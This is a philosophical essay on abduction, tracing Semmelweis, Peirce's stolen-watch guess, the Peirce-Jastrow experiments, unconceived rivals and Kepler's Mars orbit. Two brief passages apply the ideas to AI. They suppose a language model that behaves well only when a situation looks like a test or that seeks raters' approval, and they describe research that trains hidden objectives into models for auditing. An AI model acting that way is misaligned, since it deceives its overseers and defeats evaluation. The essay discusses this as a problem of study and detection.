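# Where hypotheses come from: abduction and the logic of discovery

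## The dispute over where hypotheses come from

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to an unsettled question of fact. Philosophers, statisticians and working scientists have written a great deal about how to test hypotheses, but they agree much less about how people think of them. Some hold that thinking of a hypothesis is a matter of luck or talent, and that a theory of science contributes nothing useful to understanding it. Others hold that it is a kind of reasoning, which people do well or badly and can learn to do better. The dispute matters in practice because people can only test hypotheses that someone has proposed.

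### A surprising fact and its explanations

In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis worked in a Vienna hospital with two maternity wards. Childbed fever, an often fatal infection after childbirth, killed more women in the ward where medical students trained than in the ward where midwives trained. Possible explanations included an epidemic and the patients' diet. Semmelweis came to suspect that doctors and students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands when they went from autopsies to deliveries.

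Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, borrows the Semmelweis case from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who stressed how Semmelweis framed his question. Semmelweis asked why one ward had more deaths than the other, which is narrower than asking what causes childbed fever. An epidemic or a diet common to both wards cannot explain a difference between them, so he could rule out both.

Deduction works out what must be true if something else is true. For example, if diet explains the difference, the two wards must have different diets. Induction usually means reasoning from observed cases to a general claim, as when a physician looks at many months of deaths and concludes that one ward is regularly more dangerous. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce used the word more narrowly, for the stage at which an inquirer checks predictions against the facts. Neither deduction nor induction produces the idea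 of matter on the doctors' hands. That idea comes from what Peirce called abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.

Inference to the best explanation, a term the philosopher Gilbert Harman coined in 1965, goes further. It starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that this hypothesis is true. Alan Musgrave also requires the explanation to be satisfactory in itself, since the best of several poor explanations is still poor. Harman thought he was describing roughly what Peirce had described. Jaakko Hintikka and others disagree, and Mohammadian takes a middle position, that abduction includes thinking up hypotheses and ranking them for testing but not concluding that any of them is true. Peirce wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing". Semmelweis performed an abduction when he began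 to suspect the autopsy room. He made an inference to the best explanation only later, when deaths fell after the staff began washing their hands in chlorinated lime and he concluded that his suspicion was correct.

### How generating and testing came apart

Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, wanted a single method for both generating and justifying claims. In his *Novum Organum* (1620), he told investigators to collect cases in which a property such as heat is present and cases in which it is absent, arrange them in tables, and refine the result with further trials until the property's underlying nature emerges. As Nickles (1998) explains in *Discovery, logic of*, writers of this period treated generating a claim by the correct method as close to logically deriving it, and therefore as the best justification the claim could have. Historians have changed their minds about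 how much certainty these writers expected from the method. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes Bacon's procedures as leading to secure knowledge. According to the current version, early modern authors claimed only "moral certainty", and the practice of judging a theory by its consequences was already common in the eighteenth century.

William Whewell, in his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), divided discovery into three parts. It begins with a "happy thought" whose origin nobody can trace and for which no maxims exist. The discoverer then binds the known facts together under the new idea, going back and forth between sharpening the idea and making the facts more exact, which Whewell called colligation. Finally, the discoverer verifies the idea by checking that it accounts for the known facts, predicts new ones and, ideally,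 explains facts of a different kind from those that suggested it. Whewell did not think happy thoughts were accidents, and he compared the fact that triggers one to a spark that discharges a gun already loaded and pointed. But he thought the necessary preparation could not be taught. Many twentieth-century philosophers agreed with him about this but dropped his view that colligation and verification are also parts of discovery.

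Philosophers still use the vocabulary of Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which distinguishes the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people test it and accept or reject it. Most readers took this as a division of labour, with psychologists studying discovery and philosophers studying justification. Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, denies that Reichenbach meant the two contexts to be successive periods in a scientist's work. On Laudan's reading, justification contained only what bears on the truth or falsity of the hypothesis, and discovery contained everything else about an episode, however rational. Laudan thinks this puts far too much in discovery. He notes that scientists dropped steady-state cosmology in the 1960s because it gave no account of the cosmic background radiation,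 not because anyone had refuted it. They had a good reason to prefer a theory of wider scope, but under Reichenbach's scheme that reason belongs to discovery and is therefore left to psychologists.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), Karl Popper wrote that the act of conceiving a theory neither needs logical analysis nor allows it. He granted that how a musical theme or a scientific theory occurs to someone may interest psychologists, but he called it "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge". This combines two independent claims. The first is that no logic of having ideas is possible. The second is that such a logic would not matter even if it existed, because a hypothesis passes or fails a test regardless of where it came from.

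Popper's argument does not explain why philosophers once cared so much about methods of discovery and then lost interest. In *Why was the Logic of Discovery Abandoned?*, Laudan (1980) proposed that earlier writers on method wanted certainty. Testing cannot ordinarily give it, because a false theory can have true consequences. In a note to the paper's 1981 version, Laudan allows two exceptions: an inquirer could reach certainty by checking every consequence of a theory, or by listing every possible theory and eliminating all but one. Anyone who thought both tasks hopeless needed a method of discovery that would guarantee its own results. When belief in infallible science collapsed, which Laudan dates to the 1820s and 1830s, fallible support from tests became good enough and the guarantee became unnecessary.

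Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, argues that the chronology doesn't fit Laudan's account well. John Herschel and Whewell were among the first to say that one can judge a theory without knowing how its author arrived at it, yet both also defended supposedly infallible forms of induction. Hypotheses about unobservable entities came back into favour well before infallibilism declined, and their return at first led to a search for self-correcting logics of discovery. Even if Laudan's history is right, it explains why people lost interest in a logic of discovery but doesn't refute the idea, which may still appeal to someone who has given up on certainty but wants better guesses.

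### Two senses of "logic", and a stage between guessing and believing

Part of the dispute is over what "logic of discovery" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in the narrow sense, it is a set of formal, generally applicable rules that mechanically derive new ideas from existing data. In the broad sense, it is a description of the reasoning that leads to new ideas, and "logical" means little more than "rational". Popper's denial that there is a logic of discovery is most convincing against the narrow sense, which hardly any modern defender of discovery tries to uphold. Norwood Russell Hanson argued against Popper and Reichenbach that there are reasons for suggesting a hypothesis as well as reasons for accepting it, but he was defending a pattern of reasoning rather than a mechanical procedure.

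The labels make the dispute harder to follow. Laudan complains that Hanson's abduction is really a method for evaluating hypotheses. He also says that Reichenbach, who kept discovery out of philosophy, championed a rule for projecting observed frequencies onto new cases, which is plainly a technique for finding regularities. Laudan adds that Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* denies that such a logic exists.

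The broad sense leaves room for advice, even if it may look too weak to be worth defending. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing success, and one can compare heuristics by how often they lead to a solution and how much effort they take. How much room there is for advice depends on the kind of hypothesis. Lorenzo Magnani separates selective abduction, in which a physician picks a diagnosis from a list of known diseases, from creative abduction, in which somebody forms the notion of a new disease. It is easier to see how rules could guide the physician's choice. It is still an open question whether there is a clear line between the two kinds of abduction or a continuum of hypotheses that slightly modify familiar ones.

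The two contexts leave out the stage between thinking of a hypothesis and accepting it, when someone has to decide whether to spend time and money on it. Laudan called this the context of pursuit. Pursuit means working on a hypothesis that one does not yet accept, and a hypothesis is pursuitworthy when that work is worth the time and money. Reasons for pursuit differ from reasons for belief. A physician in Vienna could sensibly have checked the diets first because the check was quick, even while thinking diet an unlikely cause. Kenneth Schaffner similarly distinguishes weak evaluations, which show that a hypothesis deserves further attention, from strong ones, which show that it is at least approximately true. Some philosophers count pursuit as late discovery and others as early justification. Where it belongs matters less than the fact that a good deal of the reasoning between thinking of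 a hypothesis and accepting it can be examined and improved. Dividing the process into generation, pursuit and acceptance is therefore more useful than Reichenbach's division into two contexts.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

If Popper was right that origins are irrelevant, a poor supply of hypotheses should only slow science down. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to think it does worse damage. Scientists may have missed unconceived alternatives, which are hypotheses that fit the evidence about as well as those under consideration but have occurred to nobody. The worry is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill on perhaps a thousand possible hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Pierre Duhem argued that evidence against the view that light is a stream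 of particles does not prove that it is a wave, because it might be some third thing.

Stanford bases the worry on the historical record. Earlier philosophers had tried to show that every theory has a rival with exactly the same predictions, and had resorted to contrived examples, such as a powerful being who makes the world look as though the theory were true. Stanford dismisses these because they threaten every belief equally. He looks instead at past theories. In mechanics, the Aristotelian account gave way to the Cartesian, then the Newtonian, then the present one. He argues that at each step the available evidence supported the later theory as well as it supported the reigning one, and that scientists had not thought of the later theory, rather than having considered and rejected it. He finds the same pattern in many fields, and infers that present theories probably have unconceived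 rivals too. The scope of this inference is disputed. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) describes it as an induction over all domains and all periods, while Stanford's stated target is theories about the fundamental makeup of nature.

Scientists often support a theory by listing the possible explanations, ruling out all but one and accepting the one that remains. This inference by elimination is valid, but *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* points out that it proves nothing if the true hypothesis was never on the list. Testing the listed hypotheses, however carefully, does not reveal the omission, because one will do better than the others whether or not the list is complete.

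Probability makes the damage precise. Let Hb be the best available hypothesis and Hc the catch-all hypothesis, which states that the truth is something not on the list. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* calculates that if the evidence eliminates every listed rival but does not count against the catch-all, the probability of Hb can rise no higher than

P(Hb) / (P(Hb) + P(Hc)).

Suppose that the best theory, Hb, and the catch-all, which covers the theories nobody has stated, each start with a probability of 0.3, and the other listed hypotheses share the remaining 0.4. Eliminating all of those others raises Hb to 0.3/0.6, or one half. If we have historical reasons to think the catch-all is at least as probable as Hb, eliminating listed rivals cannot raise Hb above one half. Evidence against the catch-all would raise that limit, but it is hard to see how anyone could collect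 evidence against a theory that nobody has stated.

Philip Kitcher's answer is to wait: show us a rival, and we will consider whether it is serious. Scientists in each of Stanford's historical cases could have said the same, and would have been wrong to feel reassured. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, has a better reply. Failing to find something is evidence that it does not exist, provided that the search would probably have found it. Let p be the share of theories in some group that have no equally well supported rival, and let s, the sensitivity of the search, be the share of theories with such a rival for which scientists have found one. Among the theories with no known rival, the share that really have none is then

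1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

Dellsén sets p, the probability that a theory has no rival, at 0.2 and s, the sensitivity of the search for rivals, at 0.9. Out of 100 theories, 20 have no rival and 80 do, and the search finds a rival for 72 of those 80. That leaves 28 theories without a known rival, of which 20, or about 71 percent, actually have none. If s were 0.3, the search would find rivals for only 24 theories, and that share would fall to about 26 percent.

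These figures are illustrations. Nobody can measure sensitivity directly, because that would require counting the rivals that everyone has missed. Dellsén offers indirect signs: how hard the subject is to think about, how willing scientists are to entertain alternatives, how many scientists there are and how skilled they are, and how long they have worked with the theory. He claims only that such signs can show that some current theories have survived a better search for rivals than discarded theories did, which weakens the induction from the failure of the discarded theories to the failure of these. That seems right, but it is only modest comfort in fundamental physics, where the subject is hardest to think about and where Newton's mechanics stood for two centuries before relativity displaced it. If confidence in a surviving hypothesis should depend on how well people searched for others,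 then the way hypotheses arise also bears on their justification, a consequence Popper would not have welcomed.

The same difficulty arises with artificial intelligence. Developers adjust a large trained system until its behavior scores well rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior. Suppose a language model gives accurate and polite answers in every trial. It may have acquired a tendency to seek accuracy, to seek the approval of whoever rates its answers, or to behave well only when the situation resembles a test. Each of these is a goal hypothesis, a claim about what the system is pursuing that would explain its behavior. An investigator who has thought of all three can design situations in which they predict different behavior. But if the system is pursuing a fourth goal, the same experiments may still clearly favor one of the three.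 Researchers have begun to study this problem by training hidden objectives into language models and asking other people to find them.

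## Peirce's stolen watch: abduction as guessing

Peirce believed that people guess the explanations of things correctly far more often than luck would allow. He illustrated this with an experience of his own in *Guessing*, an essay he wrote around 1907 that was first published in 1929, fifteen years after his death.

### The theft and the guess

Peirce worked for the United States Coast Survey, whose measurements depended on exact times, and he carried a watch that the government had bought for $350. The historian Dauben, going by Peirce's own account, dates the theft to June 21, 1879. That morning Peirce came off an overnight steamer in New York with a foggy head, took a cab to a hotel for a conference, and realized he had left the watch, its chain and his overcoat in his stateroom. When he got back to the boat, they were gone.

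Peirce had all the Black waiters on the boat, about twenty men, stand in a row. He does not explain why he suspected only them. He walked along the row and chatted with each man about something the man would not expect, hoping to see a sign of guilt, but saw none. Then he walked a few steps away and told himself that he must name somebody even without a reason. By the time he turned round, he wrote, "all shadow of doubt had vanished".

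Peirce took his suspect aside and offered him fifty dollars for the return of the things. The man said he knew nothing about them. Peirce then went to Pinkerton's detective agency and asked its New York manager to have the man followed, and arrested once he had pawned the watch. When the manager asked why he suspected this waiter, Peirce said he had no reason at all but was entirely confident. The manager sent a detective with instructions to use his own judgment. The detective learned that Peirce's suspect had been the captain's valet for years and could not have been on the deck in question, and that another waiter was a known crook. The detective followed the crook, and nothing came of it.

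A pawnbroker then responded to a $150 reward offer and described his customer so vividly that Peirce recognized the man he had picked. Peirce went to the man's apartment. The detective had no warrant and stayed on the sidewalk, so Peirce walked in alone past two protesting women and found his chain at the bottom of a trunk. Meanwhile, one of the women had slipped out. When the other suddenly invited him to search wherever he liked, Peirce inferred that the coat was somewhere else. He found it in a bundle on a neighbor's piano.

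We have only Peirce's word for all of this, given nearly thirty years after the event. He swore that he had exaggerated nothing, though he would not vouch for every detail of the conversation with the waiter. His essay also gives a reason to be cautious about his memory. It begins with a visitor who sees three quarters of a copy of a Raphael painting sticking out from behind a map, guesses that the rest is there, and six months later is ready to swear that he saw the whole picture. Peirce thought this illustrated a general law that a fully accepted conclusion tends to wipe out the memory of its premises. If he was right, he may have noticed something definite about the waiter in 1879 and forgotten it by 1907. Thomas Sebeok and Jean Umiker-Sebeok compared Peirce with Sherlock Holmes in *You know my method* (1980), although Holmes can usually name the clues that led him to a suspect and Peirce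 could not.

### The schema and Frankfurt's objection

In his 1903 Harvard lectures, Peirce said that abduction has a "perfectly definite logical form" and wrote it out in three lines (*Collected Papers* [CP] 5.189).

| Peirce's wording | The stolen watch |
|---|---|
| The surprising fact, C, is observed. | The watch, chain and overcoat have gone from the stateroom. |
| But if A were true, C would be a matter of course. | If this waiter had taken them, they would of course be gone. |
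| Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true. | So there is reason to suspect this waiter. |

The conclusion is deliberately weak, allowing only suspicion, not belief. Even so, the schema fits each of the twenty waiters equally well, and it would also fit a passenger in the next stateroom. The schema leaves out whatever made Peirce settle on one man.

The same is true of the version he had published in 1878. In that version, all the beans from this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from this bag. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) describes this as a valid deduction turned around. The deduction would infer that the beans are white because they came from the bag, while the abduction infers that they came from the bag because they are white. But the person drawing the conclusion already has the bag in mind from the first premise.

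The philosopher Harry Frankfurt turned this into an objection in 1958. Peirce claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. But the new idea, A, is already in the second premise, so in Frankfurt's words it "must have been invented before the conclusion was drawn". Paavola points out that Peirce himself wrote, immediately after the schema, that nobody can conjecture A "until its entire content is already present in the premiss". Peirce thought the content came from perception.

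In *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Mohammadian reviews the replies. Douglas Anderson argues that A arrives in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, so the premise comes first only logically. Mohammadian grants that this is possible, but points out that A could still have occurred to someone earlier by another route, which Peirce's claim rules out. Michael Hoffmann has a simpler and stronger complaint, that the schema describes how A relates to the surprising fact but not where A came from.

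Frankfurt and Hoffmann seem right about the schema. Their objection matters because Peirce wanted abduction to account for how we find a conjecture, as well as to check it. If he had offered the schema only as a check, the objection would not be serious, since deductive logic can certify a proof without explaining how the mathematician found it.

### Forming a hypothesis or choosing one

*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abductive reasoning in language models, points out that Peirce called abduction the "process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" in one place and the process of choosing a hypothesis in another. His interpreters are divided between these two descriptions.

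On the generative reading, abduction means thinking up hypotheses. Mohammadian finds this reading in Norwood Russell Hanson, Jaakko Hintikka and Daniel Campos, among others. Its best support comes from passages from 1902 and 1903 in which Peirce calls abduction "originary" and says it starts a new idea. On this reading, Peirce's abduction on the boat took place during the few steps in which one waiter came to stand out from the rest.

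On the evaluative reading, abduction is the choice of which hypothesis to test first, once somebody has thought of several. Larry Laudan, Peter Achinstein, Tomis Kapitan and Daniel McKaughan hold versions of this reading. In 1901 Peirce wrote that abduction includes a preference for one hypothesis over others that would explain the facts equally well, and he based the preference on "economy of money, time, thought, and energy". In the case of the stolen watch, the abduction would be the decision to pay to have one waiter followed.

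This second reading avoids Frankfurt's first objection because it assumes that A has already been proposed. But the schema still causes problems for it. Suppose someone wants to know why a philosopher is writing a paper. If he stood to receive a million dollars for it, his writing it would be a matter of course, but that is hardly a reason to investigate the possibility. Achinstein and Thomas Nickles both raised this kind of objection. The schema also ignores the resources a test would require, which should count heavily on the evaluative reading.

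Commentators disagree on whether Frankfurt accepted the evaluative reading. Mohammadian lists him among its defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he considered it but rejected it, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any fact and a filter that lets them all through is useless. The entry suggests a reply on Peirce's behalf. To make a fact "a matter of course" may mean to explain it satisfactorily, which is harder than merely implying it, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would pass. That may help in physics, but not on the boat, where the guilt of any of the twenty waiters would explain the missing watch equally well.

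Mohammadian takes a middle position and divides abduction into two phases. An instinctive faculty that Peirce called insight first produces a few plausible hypotheses, and deliberate rules then rank them. In Kapitan's later work and in Hoffmann's, instinct or perception similarly supplies the idea and inference takes it up. The two-phase reading does not have to explain away half of what Peirce wrote, and it fits the story of the watch, in which Peirce fixed on a man and then he and the detective had to decide whom to follow. The detective had much better grounds for his ranking than Peirce did, since he knew who had a criminal record and who worked on which deck, but by Peirce's account his ranking failed. One case cannot settle which of the two procedures works better in general.

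None of these readings settles how new the hypothesis has to be. Magnani's distinction between selective abduction, from a known list, and creative abduction bears on that question. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar line between selecting hypotheses and generating them. The waiters standing in a row were a ready-made list, so the episode shows only selection. Peirce had also drawn up the list himself, by assuming that the thief was a waiter and a Black man. If a passenger had taken the watch, Peirce's procedure would not have revealed it, and he might have accused an innocent man with the same certainty. He told the story in support of a power that he also credited to Galileo, but Galileo had no ready-made list of theories to choose from.

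### The argument for a guessing instinct

Peirce's general argument starts from the number of possible hypotheses. He wrote in *Guessing* that a being with no sense of what is relevant could connect any event with a million others, and those with one another, and so arrive at a million million explanations. In the 1903 lectures he imagined a physicist with a strange result. The positions of the planets might have caused it, or a magic word spoken a year earlier by the dowager empress of China. Yet physicists do not consider such things, and Peirce thought they come close to the correct hypothesis within a dozen guesses at most. If only one of a million million hypotheses is true, the chance that a dozen random guesses will include it is about one in 83 billion.

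Peirce concluded that the human mind developed under the laws of nature and therefore "naturally thinks somewhat after nature's pattern". Nobody supposes that a newly hatched chick works through every possible theory before it pecks at food, and he saw no reason to deny people a similar inborn leaning toward the truth. This faculty did not have to be reliable. In the same lectures he said that it is wrong more often than right, but not overwhelmingly so, which keeps the work of testing manageable.

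In 1883, Paavola shows, Peirce considered the idea that the mind is specially adapted to the universe and denied that abduction needs it. He argued that if abduction needed this adaptation, it would have no validity of its own and would only be a deduction from an unstated premise about the mind. But by 1901 he was saying that the primary hypothesis underlying all abduction is that the human mind is akin to the truth, and in 1911 he wrote that our abductive hints come straight from the Creator.

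The later argument has the form of Peirce's own schema. It is surprising that scientists guess right so quickly; if their minds were adapted to nature, this would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that their minds are adapted to nature. By Peirce's own standard, the argument justifies only a suspicion, and he called it a surmise. Paavola thinks the argument is quite weak. It shows that people have some way of finding good hypotheses more often than they would by chance, but "instinct" may be only a name for whatever lets them do so.

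It is also unclear how good the guesses are, because people remember the ones that succeed. Peirce said that he could tell "many other true tales of successful guessings", but he told none of unsuccessful ones. Someone who picks at random from twenty suspects has a one in twenty chance of being right, but over twenty such occasions the chance of being right at least once is 64 percent, and people are more likely to tell the story of the success. Science has the same problem on a larger scale. To know how few wrong guesses a physicist needs, one would have to count the guesses that were never published and decide how to treat theories that physicists once accepted and later discarded.

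Background knowledge further improves the odds of guessing correctly. Peirce gave the example of someone trying to work out what belief lies behind a man's odd behavior. If the guesser has never met the man, any belief that would account for the behavior is as good a guess as any other. If the guesser knows that the man is prone to extravagant beliefs, there are fewer candidates. Peirce called the resulting hypothesis a compound of deduction and pure guess. The physicist who ignores the dowager empress is drawing on centuries of experience of what affects laboratory apparatus, and that experience may explain most of the success Peirce attributed to instinct. If it cuts the possibilities to twenty, a dozen different guesses picked at random will include the true one 60 percent of the time.

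Peirce could answer that this knowledge had to start somewhere, and he does mention in his essay the first guesses from which science grew. But he compares instinct only with blind chance, and people can also search by learning from failed guesses. Forty yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities are enough to narrow a million million hypotheses to one. It is not obvious how people think of questions that divide the possibilities so evenly, but that is less mysterious than how they could find the truth among a million million hypotheses in a dozen guesses.

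### Guesses made without confidence

Peirce explained good guessing by the mind's adaptation to nature, but he also offered a more modest explanation, that people pick up suggestions from things they have observed without being able to say what those things were. He had experimental evidence for this. In the winter of 1883 to 1884, he and Joseph Jastrow, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, began testing the German psychologist Gustav Fechner's claim that two sensations must differ by a minimum amount before anyone can tell them apart. If Fechner was right, a person comparing two pressures that differ by less than that amount should be wrong as often as right.

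Peirce and Jastrow describe their method in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, which they presented in October 1884 and published the next year. They adapted a post-office scale so that its beam pressed on the subject's fingertip, with a kilogram in the pan as the base weight. Behind a screen, the experimenter either added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse. The color of a card from a shuffled pack decided the order. The subject then had to say whether the pressure had first risen or first fallen, and rate their confidence from 0 to 3. Zero meant having no preference for either answer, "so that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all". The two men took turns as subject, each making 150 judgments in a two-hour sitting.

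A note to the paper gives the errors for each degree of confidence. The zero-confidence judgments come out as follows.

| Subject | Added weights | Zero-confidence judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 and 60 g | 706 | 436 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,123 | 783 | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 and 20 g | 1,560 | 1,038 | 67% |

Guessing with no information would give about 50 percent correct, or 353 answers. Peirce got 436, more than six standard deviations higher, so luck is not a serious explanation. In *Guessing* he recalled making somewhat under a thousand such judgments and getting three in five right, but the published record has 3,389 judgments, two thirds of them correct.

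The experiment has some weaknesses. The only subjects were the two experimenters, who knew what they were testing. Zero confidence meant that the subject noticed no leaning when attending as closely as he conveniently could, so a more patient subject may have noticed faint leanings. Peirce and Jastrow also admit that in some of the later sets the subject unconsciously counted the two kinds of trial and answered accordingly. They mention this because the number of errors varied suspiciously little from set to set. Counting could also have raised the number of correct answers, since each pack held twelve cards of one color and thirteen of the other. But they report the problem only for groups of Jastrow's trials, and Peirce's results alone are well above chance.

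Cristalli and Jackson (2023), in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*, rebuilt the instrument and repeated the procedure. Each recorded 300 judgments, using added weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams. When they thought they were purely guessing, they too did well above chance. They were also surprised to be wrong at times when they felt very sure. They made 200 judgments in total for each weight, and did not test whether their results at the smallest one differed significantly from chance. Their results support the original finding but share its main limitation, because they too were their own subjects.

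The experiment shows that people can use a faint sensation without noticing it. Peirce and Jastrow also suggested that we learn what is going on in one another's minds largely in this way. Peirce later called his situation on the boat "almost identical" to that of the subject in the laboratory. He said that in both cases straining to detect something had got in the way, and the discrimination worked once he gave up and prepared to answer at random.

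The two situations differ more than he allowed. The subject in the laboratory chose between two answers, and the pressure on his finger depended on which was correct. On the boat there were twenty candidates, and nobody knows whether the thief showed any sign of guilt. The laboratory subject also had no confidence in his guesses, which were right about two times in three, while Peirce was certain on the boat. Cristalli and Jackson found, as Peirce and Jastrow had, that more confident answers were more often correct, so his certainty may have been some evidence that he was right. But the subjects in those experiments had practiced the task hundreds of times, and Peirce reports no comparable practice at identifying thieves. Like the row of waiters, the experiment also concerns selection, since the subjects never had to think of an answer themselves.

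### Whether an instinct can be an inference

Guessing hardly seems to be a kind of reasoning if good guesses come from sensations that the guesser cannot identify. Peirce wrote around 1902 that reasoning "cannot be unconsciously performed", because it has to be deliberate and open to criticism. By that standard, his guess on the boat was not reasoning. Arthur Burks, Kapitan and McKaughan each raise this objection to the generative reading, and Mohammadian thinks it refutes any account on which abduction is only generation. Peirce insisted that abduction is an inference, and an instinct does not seem to be one.

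Peirce knew this sounded odd. In 1901 he granted that one can easily define inference to exclude guessing, and said he included it because there was no better class to put it in. R. B. Braithwaite took that to mean that Peirce had merely called an act of insight reasoning. Anderson replies that Peirce joined insight and reasoning on purpose, and that the inquirer keeps some control over which suggestions to take up. In 1908 Peirce distinguished an argument, which is any process of thought that reasonably tends to produce a definite belief, from an argumentation, which starts from explicitly stated premises. An unexplained hunch could therefore be an argument without being an argumentation. He soon stopped separating reason from instinct, writing in 1913 that "Reason is a sort of instinct".

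Paavola thinks that Peirce never resolved the problem, and proposes treating abductive instinct and abductive inference as two processes that both lead from slight clues to a conjecture. In inference, the inquirer states the clues and asks what would explain them together. Instinct works by association, and the inquirer may not know what the clue was. Peirce wanted a different account, but this one is more useful to anyone who hopes to guess better, because the two processes are improved in different ways. An inquirer can write down stated clues, add to them and show them to other people. Picking up on unnoticed clues depends on familiarity with the subject, which comes from practice, not rules. Paavola (2006), in *On the Origin of Ideas*, uses Semmelweis's work on childbed fever as his main example of the method, and says explicitly that a theory of abduction cannot supply a manual or an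 algorithm for making discoveries.

### Guessing about artificial minds

Peirce traced the guessing instinct to animals' need to find food and reproduce, which suggests where it should fail. Finding food requires some grasp of how physical things behave. To mate and rear young, the higher animals also need, in the words of *Guessing*, some insight into "what is passing in the minds of their fellows". Our ancestors never had to deal with artificial minds, which are not fellows in Peirce's sense either.

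Language models are a particularly awkward case because they learn from human writing, and so produce sentences that would be signs of sincerity, unease or guilt if they came from a person. People will react to those signs much as Peirce reacted to the waiters, whether or not the model has those states. People could therefore be very confident in a guess about what the model is pursuing even if the guess is worth very little. Peirce's broader claim, that our minds follow nature's pattern because nature's laws formed them, does not help much. Everything obeys those laws, including computers, so the claim gives no reason to expect better guesses about one thing than about another.

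Peirce's definition of instinct gives more reason for hope. He included habits learned from early training and tradition, and he thought experience could modify an instinct. People who work with AI systems every day may therefore develop a feel for them, provided they find out when they have guessed wrong. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020), which applies Peirce's account of abduction to the explanation of AI systems, describes an abductive hypothesis as one that stands until experience contradicts it or suggests a better one. But experience may be slow to do either when the hypothesis is about a system's goals, because different goals can lead to the same behavior.

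Peirce's story is about a man, and the two runs of the pressure experiment are about a weight on a finger, so neither provides evidence about any of this. A direct test could borrow Peirce and Jastrow's method. Experimenters would train known objectives into several models, let people talk to them, and make each person choose an objective from a list, even when the choice felt like nonsense. If the choices made with zero confidence were correct more often than chance would predict, people would be picking up real information about the objectives. Because people would choose from a list, the test would not show whether anyone could think of an objective that was missing from it.

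## Kepler and the orbit of Mars: Hanson's logic of discovery

The example of abduction Peirce admired most, Johannes Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars, took years of calculation. In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Kepler concluded that Mars travels around the sun in an ellipse, although astronomers had built the paths of planets out of circles since antiquity. The *Astronomia Nova* page of Kepler's Discovery, an online guide to the book, points out that Kepler was unusual in publishing the history of his search along with its result. Philosophers can therefore examine which of his steps were reasoning and which were luck.

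### From the circle to the oval

Kepler worked from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. Astronomers knew that planets speed up and slow down, and they explained part of this by placing the sun a little to one side of the center of a planet's circular orbit. For Mars, the distance from the sun to the center is about 0.0926 of the circle's radius, a fraction called the eccentricity, e. A line through the sun and the center crosses the orbit where the planet is farthest from the sun and where it is nearest.

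Kepler's first serious model kept the circular orbit and an old device, a second off-center point from which the planet would appear to turn at a steady rate. With the right settings, the model gave the direction of Mars to within about two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), but it put Mars at the wrong distance. When Kepler changed the settings to correct the distances, the directions were off by as much as eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the apparent width of the moon. He refused to blame the observations because, as the Linda Hall Library explains, he knew that Tycho's were accurate to within four arcminutes.

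The error showed that something in the model was false, but not what. Kepler kept the circle for the time being and gave up the steady turning. He believed that a force from the sun pushes the planets along and weakens with distance, so that Mars moves fastest where it is nearest. To find how long Mars takes to cover a stretch of its orbit, he had to add up its distances from the sun at every point along the way. He replaced this endless sum with the area enclosed by that stretch and the lines from its ends to the sun. This gave him the area rule, now called his second law: the line from the sun to a planet sweeps over equal areas in equal times. Historians disagree about which of the first two laws he discovered first. The Linda Hall Library puts the area rule first, while Scientific American's *How did Kepler Discover his First Two Laws?* (1972) says the ellipse more likely came first.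 Both may be right, if Kepler used areas as a shortcut before he found the ellipse and treated the rule as exact only afterward.

Kepler then worked out Mars's distance from the sun at several places in its orbit. At the sides, midway between the farthest and nearest points, Mars was closer to the sun than a circle allowed, so he needed a narrower curve. Geometers knew that a planet traces an off-center circle if it rides on a small circle whose center moves around the sun on a larger one, provided both turn at the same steady rate. Kepler kept the small circle steady but made the motion on the large one follow the area rule. After the planet's farthest point, the turning of the small circle then gets ahead of the motion on the large one and carries the planet inside the original circle, which produces an egg-shaped oval. The construction had no quantity that Kepler could adjust to improve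 the fit. According to *Kepler's Differential Equations* (Holder, 2011), the oval took him the whole of 1604 because he had to calculate the motion by hand in one-degree steps, before anyone had invented logarithms.

### The number 429

If the circle's radius is 100,000, the oval lies 858 inside the circle at the sides of the orbit. According to Kepler's observations, the orbit lies only about half that far inside, 429 or slightly more, and Holder puts the difference at three to four times the observational error. Kepler could not see what would cut off a strip of that width.

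He was still worrying about this when, "perhaps by chance", he came across a number from another part of his work. Astronomers kept track of the angle at the planet between the directions of the sun and the circle's center. For Mars this angle is at most 5°18′, whose secant is 1.00429, or 100,429 in Kepler's units. Kepler writes, in Holder's translation, "I woke up like from a dream and saw new light."

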